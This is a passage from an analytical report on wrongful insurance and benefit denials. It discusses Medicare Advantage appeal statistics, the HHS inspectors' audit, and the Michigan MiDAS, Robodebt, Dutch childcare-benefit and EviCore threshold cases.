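| People with less education | No difference found | No difference found | UMass Amherst |
| People in worse health | Not reported | Less often | *Rationing by Inconvenience* |
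| Black Medicaid patients | Not reported | Less often | *Rationing by Inconvenience* |

Success rates differ only slightly by income. According to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025), households earning under $50,000 overturned about 48% of refusals, and those earning over $100,000 overturned 52%. Education seems to matter less than one might expect. In KFF's survey, college graduates were slightly more likely than others to say some part of their insurance was confusing. Horný suspects time is the real obstacle, because people in low-paid jobs often can't spend hours on the phone.

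Poor health is the disadvantage most relevant to Medicare Advantage, where disputed care often follows a hospital stay. It is also the hardest to study, because people too ill to appeal may also be too ill to answer a survey.

### Winning and then receiving another notice

A patient who wins a fast appeal keeps her coverage, but the insurer can send a new notice within days. Acentra Health is the quality improvement organisation that decides these appeals in 29 states. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 27% of the Medicare Advantage termination notices in its nursing-facility cases were repeats within the same stay, and one patient received 12. When patients appealed a repeat notice, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. These figures come from Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, written for the Center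 for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients.

Acentra also reported an average of 2.7 repeats per patient, which can't be an average over all patients because repeats would then outnumber first notices. If it covers only patients with at least one repeat, about one in seven patients received a repeat.

The 77% applies only to repeat notices, so it isn't the error rate for termination notices in general. Coverage ends for patients who lose an appeal, so a repeat notice usually goes to someone whom a reviewer recently found to need care. Across all Medicare Advantage appeals, Acentra sided with the patient in 48% of cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). If 27% of those appeals concerned repeat notices, patients won about 37% of their first appeals.

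Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2024) reports that from May to July 2024, reviewers initially disagreed with 37% of traditional Medicare's notices and 42% of insurers' notices. The number of appeals differed far more. Medicare Advantage members made up about 52% of Medicare patients in Acentra's states but filed 93% of the nursing-facility appeals over the full year, or about 12 times as many per person. Because the reversal rates were similar, insurers had far more decisions reversed per member than traditional Medicare did. Patients' incentives may explain some of the difference, because people in traditional Medicare most often leave on day 20, when full coverage ends and daily charges begin.

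Acentra also found that 92% of Medicare Advantage patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when their notice arrived, but this isn't the share of notices that were wrongful. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only when a patient needs skilled care daily and can't practically receive it elsewhere. Since the reversal rate was only 48%, many patients probably needed care less often than daily or could get it at home.

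Repeat notices are stronger evidence against an insurer than first ones. An insurer may not know that its first notice was wrong, but by the second it usually has a recent outside ruling on the same patient. Acentra's chief medical officer said that insurers often repeated refusals at regular intervals, such as weekly. That suggests they were following a schedule more than responding to changes in patients' health, though an insurer could also have a legitimate policy of reassessing every patient weekly. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) lists insurers' reliance on timelines as one possible cause of repeated appeals. It also attributes them to nursing facilities whose records don't show why a patient still needs daily care.

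Lipschutz describes Mrs S, an 82-year-old who entered a nursing facility with a broken leg and multiple sclerosis. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks. Her insurer sent the first termination notice after seven days, and she appealed that one and five more over the next six weeks, spending about 20 hours a week on the appeals. During this time she developed severe pressure wounds. After the last refusal she left, the wounds got worse, and surgeons amputated her leg. We can't tell from one case, chosen by an advocacy group, how often this happens, or whether a longer stay would have saved her leg. But it shows how much work a patient may have to do to keep care she has already won.

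A patient who faces repeated denials must win every appeal to keep her coverage. If she has a 77% chance of winning each appeal, her chance of winning five in a row is about 27%. If there is also a 10% chance each time that she is too tired or ill to file, it falls to 16%. Real appeals aren't independent, and some patients recover between notices, but even a high reversal rate can leave most patients without coverage after a few rounds.

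Repeat appeals by the same patient also distort the reversal rate. Suppose nine patients appeal once and lose, while a tenth wins 11 appeals and loses the twelfth. Reviewers have reversed 11 of 21 notices, or 52%, but only one patient in ten ever won. If a patient won five appeals and gave up before filing a sixth, the statistics would include her five reversals but not her loss of coverage.

### Are the unappealed refusals weaker?

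Some people let a refusal stand because their case is weak, and others because they are ill, busy or unaware of their rights. We need to know how many people are in each group.

Some people read the rules, decide that the insurer is right and don't appeal, but people who don't know they can appeal never weigh the strength of their case. Unless their doctors appeal for them, the refusals they receive should be about as likely to be wrongful as refusals in general. If anything like 45% of Medicare patients who don't appeal are unaware that they can, the unappealed cases can't all be weak. However, the survey covered younger people with private insurance, and Medicare patients know more about their rights.

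A group that appeals less because it is choosier should win more often. In Horný and Hoagland's results, minority patients fit this pattern, and the researchers suggest that some may have contested only refusals that were unmistakably wrong. They also suggest that minority patients may face more obstacles, such as doctors with fewer resources. Low-income patients also contested fewer refusals, but they won less often. Either their cases were weaker or they and their doctors were less able to argue them. If the second explanation is right, reviewers uphold some wrongful refusals of poor patients, and the reversal rate understates how many refusals were wrong.

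The records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show which refusals were wrong, or whether the patient or the doctor contested them. About two in five refusals came from a provider's billing mistake or an insurer's processing error. Such mistakes should be correctable whoever the patient is, so when low-income patients contest fewer of these refusals, some that could have been reversed probably stand.

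A trial that randomly assigned people to receive help with an appeal would be a much better test, but there doesn't seem to be one. The closest evidence comes from the consumer assistance programmes that some states run. According to the Commonwealth Fund, these programmes recovered more than $18 million for patients in the first year of federal grants, and Connecticut's recovered $4.3 million in 2021. These sums show that help can win money for patients, but they don't show what share of unappealed refusals was wrongful. People who seek out such a programme may have unusually strong cases, and only 3% of those with an insurance problem in KFF's survey had contacted one.

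Unappealed refusals are probably wrongful less often than appealed ones. The government inspectors' 2022 audit suggests this, since 13% of the refusals it sampled were for requests that met Medicare's rules, while insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that were appealed. But the unappealed group can still contain more wrongful refusals in total if it is several times as large.

### Appeals written with AI

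A patient can now ask a chatbot to explain a refusal and draft an appeal, or use a specialised service such as Claimable. Yaver says such services are multiplying, and she worries that decisions about care could become an exchange between two AI programs.

Independent figures on how these tools have changed appeal rates in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and appeals began rising before the tools were common. Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2025) reports that the number of appeals Acentra receives has risen by 198% since August 2019, while the number of people with Medicare has grown by 10%. Most of that rise can't simply be credited to AI, because insurers may also have sent more termination notices.

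AI should help most with appeals where writing is the main obstacle. If appealing a $200 claim costs a doctor's office $100 in staff time, and software cuts that to $10, many small claims become worth contesting. AI should help less with a fast appeal from a nursing facility, because the reviewer relies heavily on the medical records. If the chart leaves out the patient's need for daily therapy, a good letter won't correct it, although a chatbot could tell the family to ask the facility to update it.

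A rise in appeals would normally lower the reversal rate, because people who appeal only when it becomes easy tend to have weaker cases. Take 1,000 nursing-facility refusals at the June 2024 rates, with 180 appeals and 171 reversals. Suppose AI tools lead to another 220 appeals, half of which succeed. The reversal rate falls from 95% to about 70%, but the number of reversals rises from 171 to 281. If those reversals are correct, the minimum share of refusals that were wrong rises from 17% to 28%. A regulator who looked only at the reversal rate would conclude that the insurer had improved, even though it had refused the same requests.

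The reversal rate could also stay high if the new appellants have cases as strong as the old ones, or if the tools write better appeals for everyone. Insurers receiving many more letters might also concede inexpensive cases to save staff time, and those reversals wouldn't be evidence of error. At Medicare's independent reviewer, however, the reversal rate fell between 2016 and 2022 while the number of cases rose. The Commonwealth Fund says the especially sharp fall for services including home health and nursing care needs further research.

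Under the earlier formula for the gain from refusing, each additional successful appeal would also make wrongful refusals less profitable for insurers. This weaker incentive to refuse would protect even patients who never use the tools, provided the insurer can't tell in advance who will.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have someone review refusals without waiting for an appeal. Medicare Advantage does this only for refusals that an insurer has already upheld on appeal. The patient or doctor must still make the first appeal, so the 82% of nursing-facility refusals that nobody appeals never receive this review.

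Reviewing every refusal that nobody appealed would be a huge task. Insurers issued about 3.6 million such prior authorization refusals in 2024, more than 20 times the number of cases the independent reviewer received in 2022. Starting with costly care after a hospital stay, or with a random sample, might be more realistic. Reviewers would also need complete records, because a refusal caused by a missing page will look correct to anyone who doesn't have that page.

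Reversal rates also depend on the reviewer's standards. According to the American College of Physician Advisors, the independent reviewer received 2,682 cases in 2025 over insurers' refusals to cover care in long-term care hospitals, and decided two for the patient. Insurers may have already conceded every good case, or the reviewer may almost never disagree with them. If the second explanation is correct, sending the reviewer more cases would reverse very few refusals.

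If accurate reviewers examined every refusal, the reversal rate would equal the wrongful refusal rate. In the invented audit, it would drop from 95% to 30% with no change in the insurer's conduct. Reversal rates from before and after the introduction of universal review would therefore not be comparable.

Lipschutz proposes that an insurer that loses a fast appeal should wait at least 14 days before sending another notice. CMS asked for comments on giving patients more time but didn't adopt a longer period. A waiting period would sometimes make insurers pay for patients who had recovered, since reviewers agreed with the insurer in 23% of repeat appeals. An exception for a documented change in the patient's condition would reduce that cost.

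Since January 2025, CMS has required an insurer that lost the previous appeal to state what has changed in the patient's condition. The insurer can still send another notice, but the requirement produces useful evidence. If the insurer names no change, or gives the same vague reason to hundreds of patients, it will have trouble arguing that it looked at each case afresh. Lipschutz takes Acentra's figures as a sign that insurers aren't following the requirement closely enough, but the figures are a poor test because eight of the twelve months came before it took effect. He wants CMS to write the requirement into regulation and add penalties that grow with each violation.

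He also wants insurers to give more weight to the doctors and therapists treating the patient. These clinicians have seen the patient, and the insurer's reviewer often hasn't. But a nursing facility may earn more from a longer stay, so its staff aren't neutral either. It might be simpler to send every repeat notice to the outside reviewer automatically, so that patients like Mrs S don't have to file again.

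Better reporting would show who doesn't appeal, although it wouldn't help anyone to do so. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the number of requests, refusals and appeals as well as percentages, but not by type of service. KFF notes that current guidance also tells insurers to combine all levels of appeal in one figure, which mixes insurers' own reversals with outside reviewers' rulings. Data on individual requests, which HHS OIG has recommended, would let researchers separate the two. If the data also covered termination notices and linked them to each patient's stay, researchers could count repeat notices and see whether the sickest patients stop appealing first.

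Massachusetts has shown that detailed figures can lead to action. In 2025 it required insurers in part of its private market to submit prior authorization data by type of service. The state then banned prior authorization for a wide range of in-network care, including some services that insurers nearly always approved.

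## Audits and inquiries that did not depend on appeals

US government inspectors reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization refusals, including some that nobody had appealed, and found an error rate of 13%. Reviews of automated decisions about unemployment pay in Michigan, welfare debts in Australia and childcare benefits in the Netherlands found much worse failures. In the Netherlands, appeals had given almost no warning of the problem.

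### A random sample of insurers' refusals

The HHS Office of Inspector General sampled refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. These insurers covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. The inspectors picked 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They then excluded ineligible cases, such as requests for extras that traditional Medicare doesn't cover, which left 247 prior authorization refusals and 183 payment refusals.

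The inspectors used a stratified sample, grouping insurers by their number of refusals and sampling each group separately. They took a smaller share of files from the busiest insurers to limit the burden on them. Two insurers issued 42% of the prior authorization refusals but supplied only 50 of the 247 files, so each of those files represents about 104 refusals, compared with about 21 for each file from the nine insurers with the fewest refusals. One more wrongful refusal among the 50 would have raised the overall estimate by 0.8 percentage points. This helps explain why the 13.3% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 8.9% to 19.3%.

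Specialists in medical billing first checked each file against the rule the insurer had cited. If the answer depended on the patient's condition, a doctor read the medical records. A doctor who thought the care unnecessary could settle the case alone, but the inspectors accepted a finding that it was necessary only if a panel of three agreed. The 13% may be too low, because this procedure double-checked mainly the answers that went against the insurer. It may also be too high, because the inspectors collected the files three months after the refusals, and some files may have contained records the insurer didn't have when it refused.

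The earlier estimate that appeals repaired 44% of wrongful refusals combined the 13% wrongful refusal rate with insurers' counts of refusals and reversals for 2018. It is an upper limit because some of the reversed refusals may have been correct. The two sources also don't match well, since the 13% comes from one week in 2019 at 15 insurers and the counts cover every insurer in 2018. Across the confidence interval for the 13%, the estimate ranges from 30% to 65%.

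The audit also used the same files to estimate how many wrongful refusals were reversed. About 2.8% of all refusals were for requests that met Medicare's rules and were overturned within three months, mostly because someone appealed. That is about a fifth of the 13.3%, so nearly four in five wrongful refusals still stood when the inspectors asked for the files. The 2.8% estimate also has a wide margin, from 1.4% to 5.7%, and some patients may have won later. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrongful prior authorization refusal that anyone appealed, so the ones still standing were those nobody had appealed.

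An outsider with only the 2018 counts could have calculated that the wrongful refusal rate was at least about 5.7%. The rate in the random sample was more than twice that.

Refusals to pay for care already given show another weakness of official appeal counts. The inspectors estimated that 18.1% of these refusals broke the rules, and that insurers reversed about a third of those within three months, or 6.3% of all payment refusals. Yet in 2018 insurers reported reversing only 258,524 of 56.2 million payment refusals (less than 0.5%) after an appeal. Much of the gap probably exists because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer contest unpaid bills through a separate dispute process, where the insurer can correct many mistakes without adding to its official appeals.

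### What the inspectors found in the files

Insurers often refused prior authorization because they applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain. One refused a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the reviewing doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with a cane alone. In another case, doctors wanted a follow-up scan to find out whether a growth on a patient's adrenal gland was cancer. A different insurer refused it because the growth was under two centimetres wide and a year had not yet passed.

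Each insurer adopted these criteria deliberately. Whether that amounted to tuning depends on what the governing rules allowed, which was unclear in 2019. Under Medicare's manual, insurers' criteria could be no more restrictive than Medicare's own coverage policies, but CMS officials told the inspectors that insurers could add criteria that rested on evidence and didn't contradict Medicare's rules. The inspectors therefore couldn't determine whether CMS would have found some of the refusals improper. CMS has since issued guidance, and in September 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed that recommendation as implemented. An audit that found the same criteria in use today would be considerably stronger evidence of tuning.

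In other cases, insurers asked for documents they didn't need, then refused when the doctor failed to send them. One said it lacked information about a patient's earlier use of Botox for incontinence, although the original request had included it. These cases are relevant to the argument by AHIP, the insurers' association, that reversals often follow late paperwork, because the late documents weren't always needed. One insurer refused a cancer patient a scan and reversed itself five weeks later, after her doctor appealed and sent more information. In the insurer's records this would look like an incomplete request, but the inspectors' panel found that the first request already contained enough information.

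Care after a hospital stay was among the services that insurers most often wrongly refused. They typically said that a cheaper kind of care would be enough. In 2018 traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for a stay in a nursing facility and $3,089 for a course of home health care, so an insurer with similar costs would save about $8,500 by replacing the stay with home care. In one sampled case, the insurer offered home care to a patient with bedsores and a skin infection who could stand for only a few minutes, then reversed its decision on appeal.

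Payment refusals included clearer examples of model error. At one insurer, faulty programming matched a physical therapist's bill to the wrong taxpayer number, so the therapist appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspectors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other bills. Staff also overlooked documents and misread rules.

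The inspectors traced wrongful refusals both to criteria the insurers had chosen and to unintended mistakes. They couldn't tell how much of the 13% came from each, because they had too few wrongful refusals in each group of insurers to project the causes onto all refusals. They sampled no approvals, so they couldn't check whether insurers also approved requests by mistake. And they did not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

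### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system that compared what people reported when claiming benefits with their employers' wage records. According to claimants who later sued the state, when the two disagreed, the software spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter could appear to have hidden income. They said the system then sent questions to the claimant's online account, which people who no longer drew benefits had little reason to check, and could find the person guilty of fraud if no answer came within ten days.

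The system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and reexamined cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The state later reviewed the findings whether or not anyone had appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings in the first batch were wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), this figure covers decisions by the computer system. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations, which implies that the batch contained roughly 21,500 findings.

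A fuller review followed in 2017, with lower error rates and many more cases.

| Findings the state reviewed | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First review, software alone | About 21,500 | 93% |
| Fuller review, software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Fuller review, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The fuller review supports a total of about 44,000 false accusations, or 70% of the findings, which is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Some accounts apply the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 58,000. The error rate was about half as high when a person had been involved as when none had, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, so we can't credit them with the whole difference. An accusation counts as false here if the state could not sustain the finding of fraud. Some of the people falsely accused may have been overpaid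 through an honest mistake.

Appeals had correctly indicated that many of the fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's auditor general found only 8% of them upheld on appeal, a reversal rate of about 92%. If that figure and the fuller review cover similar cases, wrongly accused people appealed about five times as often as the others. This selection was weaker than in Medicare Advantage, and it could hardly have made the reversal rate very misleading, because most of the findings were wrong anyway. The two programmes' reversal rates differed much less than their error rates. Medicare Advantage had a reversal rate of 75% and an error rate of about 13%, while Michigan's rates were about 92% and 70%.

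The auditor general found that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. Appeals could not show how many people this affected. Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds.

#### Penalties as revenue

Michigan charged a penalty of up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $4,000 on top of repayment. The state could take in several times the sum in dispute, while an insurer that wrongly refuses care saves at most the cost of that care.

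Michigan's unemployment agency put penalties into a contingent fund, which grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. The state had been short of money for years. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession pushed the state's unemployment above 15%.

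These sums give the state a strong motive, but they don't show that officials designed the system to accuse innocent people. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who had exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that this fall was no accident and was "baked into the system". However, Michigan had also passed laws restricting eligibility two years before it introduced MiDAS, and those would have lowered the share even if the software had worked perfectly.

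The record most clearly supports the view that the agency tolerated error. Judges were rejecting nearly all of the fraud findings that reached them, and the agency received their rulings. It began requiring human review in 2015, shortly before the auditor general reported, but for at least part of the preceding 22 months it had reason to know that something was badly wrong. There is also some evidence of tuning, since officials decided that the system could treat silence as proof of fraud and that no employee needed to check, and both choices favoured the state. But the record contains no document showing that officials expected these choices to produce false accusations and went ahead anyway.

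The litigation did not establish what anyone had intended. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that part of a case against individual officials could proceed. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which took effect after people had waited nearly nine years.

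### Robodebt and the use of average income

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to find people who had earned more than they reported while receiving welfare payments. Claimants had reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office had only a yearly total. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each two-week period.

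Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting that she now earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified benefit rules, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
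|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$150 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt comes to A$5,850, although she received exactly what she was entitled to. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported it, the average would have matched her reports and produced no debt. The method therefore worked for people with steady wages but not for those who moved in and out of work, as people on benefits often do.

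The scheme's errors also ran in one direction, against the people it assessed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the department looked for fortnights in which a person's average income exceeded the income they had reported. The department then invited the person to prove the average wrong, and demanded repayment if they couldn't. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

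#### What officials knew

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. It could compel evidence and read internal papers that an appeal about one person's debt would rarely reveal. Catherine Holmes, the judge who led it, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

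The inquiry found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned officials before the scheme began that using averages to decide entitlement was unlawful. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, knew about both and played a central part in wording the proposal.

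Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services while they prepared the proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson of Social Services, for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

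The Ombudsman had opened his own investigation when public criticism grew, without waiting for appeals. In April 2017 it wrongly concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Royal Commission found that officials had given investigators a false account of the 2014 legal advice and withheld the instructions the lawyers had based it on. An outside auditor who depends on the deployer for documents can be misled about the rules as well as about individual cases.

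#### Appeals the department lost

From 2016, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won rulings that questioned whether income averaging could legally prove a debt. Bill Shorten, government services minister in the government that later set up the Royal Commission, described these rulings to parliament in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department accepted its losses in the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

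The department could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the decision not to do so protected the government from bad publicity. Accepting the rulings also cost the department little. If 1,000 people each faced the A$5,850 debt in the example, and five appealed and won, the department would give up A$29,250 and could still pursue the other 995 for A$5.8 million.

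The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key decision or the 2014 legal advice. She said her branch of 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal issued each year (The New Daily, 2023). But the branch didn't need to read them all to notice a series of rulings against the method behind the whole scheme.

Each tribunal member who rejected averaging gave a reason that applied to hundreds of thousands of other people, so a reversal rate, high or low, would have been a poor summary of these appeals. One such ruling can be better evidence than a high reversal rate because it identifies a fault that every decision shares. A patient who wins a nursing-facility appeal, by contrast, usually proves something only about her own condition.

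Robodebt fits the definition of tuning better than MiDAS does. Officials chose an input that lawyers had told them could not legally serve as proof, and they designed the comparison to produce debts but not credits. The evidence is stronger against the officials who wrote the proposal than against the ministers who approved it, because the Royal Commission found that it left out the essential facts. After the tribunal rulings, the department's conduct also counts as tolerated error.

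The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after Australia's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the 2020 class-action settlement was worth A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission published what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations fully or in principle, including a system for identifying tribunal rulings that raise wider legal problems and bringing them to a department's attention.

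### Dutch childcare benefits and appeals that failed

In the Netherlands, parents who appealed usually had a weak case under the highest court's interpretation of the law. The government paid working parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Under what officials called the "all or nothing" approach, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share or if a signature was missing.

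The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. Its own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), lists examples of what parents could and could not prove. In a case from January 2018, the family had received €17,061 and could account for all but €190 of it, or 1.1%. The all-or-nothing approach still required them to repay the full amount, whereas a proportionate rule would have required roughly €190.

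The court issued 1,591 rulings about the allowance between 2008 and 2020, and around 1,000 concerned decisions to set it at zero. Some parents won in lower courts, but the tax authority appealed and the Council of State sided with it, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law. The tax authority's final record in court suggested that it was applying the rules properly.

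For parents with small gaps in their records, the share of wrongful decisions that the court would reverse (*s* in the earlier correction formula) was close to zero. More appeals or lawyers for every parent would not have helped, because the court shared the tax authority's reading of the law. The court now says that full repayment was appropriate where parents could prove none of their costs, but not where they could prove some of them. It has apologised for keeping to its earlier reading too long.

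#### How the tax authority chose the rule

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the law did not explicitly require the all-or-nothing approach, although the court's rulings make harsh legislation seem like the problem. In 2009 the tax authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could reclaim the whole allowance from parents who had not paid their share. He advised that it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading could be defended. The tax authority chose the strict reading and argued for it in court.

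Winning in court made the policy harder for the government to change. In late 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted parents in one fraud case to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full repayment that December, his officials told him he no longer had a legal alternative, and he accepted their advice. In this case, failed appeals hid the injustice, and officials also used them as a reason to continue it.

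Funding also played a part. In 2013 the tax authority received €25 million for additional checks on benefits, on the condition that it recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Its benefits department worked under this condition until 2019. Under such a target, staff get credit for finding parents' mistakes but not for confirming that a parent was entitled to the money.

From 2011 the tax authority used a model to flag suspicious applications, which helped determine whom staff would check. The model learned from earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality improper and discriminatory. Suppose 10% of parents in every group have a small gap in their records, and the tax authority checks 5% of Dutch citizens and 20% of other applicants.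 About five of every 1,000 citizens and 20 of every 1,000 non-citizens would lose a year's allowance, although the two groups' records were equally good. An appeal court that looked at one file at a time would see a genuine gap in each.

#### Suspicion of whole groups

The tax authority also stopped payments to all the parents who used a particular childcare agency before investigating them individually. Officials assumed that about 80% of such parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support this. In one well-known case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the parents continued to face demands for repayment.

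Senior officials knew that the approach would harm innocent people. In 2015 they noted that they should consult politicians about the "dilemma" of its effect on the 20%. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared. In March 2017 an internal adviser recommended compensating the parents in the case where investigators had found no fraud, but managers decided not to. Parliament did not see her full memo until late 2020.

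Parents with large debts could normally ask for a repayment plan matched to their income. The tax authority refused such plans to people it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label it gave to 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. When the government checked a random sample, it found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by 2020 criteria. Like the review in Michigan, this check didn't depend on who had complained. But the 94% includes cases where officials hadn't recorded a reason or told the parents what it was, so it isn't the share of people shown to be honest.

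The group-based stops are good evidence of tuning. Officials gave instructions that they knew would take money from entitled parents, and a court later condemned how they had stopped the payments. The all-or-nothing approach is harder to classify, because until October 2019 the highest court said that the rules allowed it. The court later found that the rules had never required it, and the tax authority had turned down a milder option that its own lawyer considered lawful. Whether a deployer counts as having tuned a system can therefore depend on who interprets the rules, and when. But once officials had seen what the approach did to families with minor gaps in their paperwork, they were at least tolerating a harm they could have tried to end.

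Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry criticised the Council of State for approving the approach even after its consequences had become known. The court changed its position in two rulings on 23 October 2019. In one, a parent had failed to account for 13.6% of the allowance for 2014, and the facts resembled those of many cases that parents had lost. A rise in the reversal rate after that date would have reflected the court's new standard, even if the tax authority's decisions had stayed the same.

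More than 68,000 people have since come forward as victims. That number isn't a count of wrongful decisions either, because the government has also paid some compensation by mistake. NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly.

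## Company records on thresholds, savings and expected appeals

Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands traced harmful decisions to choices officials wrote down. Some US health insurers have left similar records. A Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, and journalists have obtained internal papers about Cigna and its subsidiary EviCore. The Senate material is stronger evidence because the subcommittee quotes the companies' minutes, emails and slides and includes some of their objections. The press accounts rely more on former employees, most of whom wouldn't give their names.

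### EviCore's adjustable threshold

More than 100 insurers hire EviCore to decide prior authorization requests for scans, heart tests, cancer treatment and other specialised care. In 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore could raise or lower the number of refusals by adjusting an algorithm that some insiders called "the dial".

EviCore's algorithm estimates a request's chance of approval from what the doctor's office has entered. If the estimate reaches a cut-off, the software approves the request immediately. Otherwise a nurse or doctor compares the request with EviCore's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can refuse it. Five former employees said that EviCore could move the cut-off. A cut-off of 75% would send staff only the more doubtful requests, while one of 95% would also send them many that they would probably approve.

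The next table applies this to 1,000 invented requests, assuming that the software predicts its reviewers' decisions accurately.

| Predicted chance of approval | Requests | Refusals if staff review them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 |
| 75% to 95% | 300 | 45 |
| Below 75% | 200 | 100 |

With the cut-off at 75%, staff review 200 requests and refuse 100. At 95%, they review 500 and refuse 145. Refusals rise by 45%, although the model, the guidelines and the patients are the same.

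The 45 extra refusals might all be correct, because the software would otherwise have approved some care that patients didn't need. But reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when they are rushed. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, said she had to review at least 15 cases an hour, which left about four minutes for each. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the requests they see, raising the cut-off increases wrongful refusals from 10 to 25.

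Former employees said EviCore adjusted the algorithm when it wasn't saving clients enough money to justify EviCore's contracts, sometimes without telling the clients. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could ask EviCore to approve more. If the employees are right, EviCore chose its refusal rate partly for commercial reasons unrelated to what patients were entitled to, but their account doesn't show how many refusals broke the rules.

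EviCore promised insurers that they would pay out $3 less for every $1 they spent on its services. Its salespeople also boasted of a 15% increase in refusals. Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate, but under a "risk contract", EviCore takes over the cost of the care. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore kept the cost to $9 million, EviCore could keep the $1 million difference or share it with the insurer.

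Cigna, replying for EviCore, said it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that their developers work separately from reviewers. EviCore said its reviewers follow the same medical guidelines for every client. These statements are compatible with the former employees' account, because software that can only approve requests will still lead to more refusals if the company sets it to approve fewer. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a reviewer for reducing payments.

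EviCore's refusal rate in Arkansas was almost 20% from 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage overall in 2022. The gap is weak evidence of a strict setting, because EviCore handles costly, specialised procedures that doctors may be more likely to order unnecessarily.

#### Requests that never become refusals

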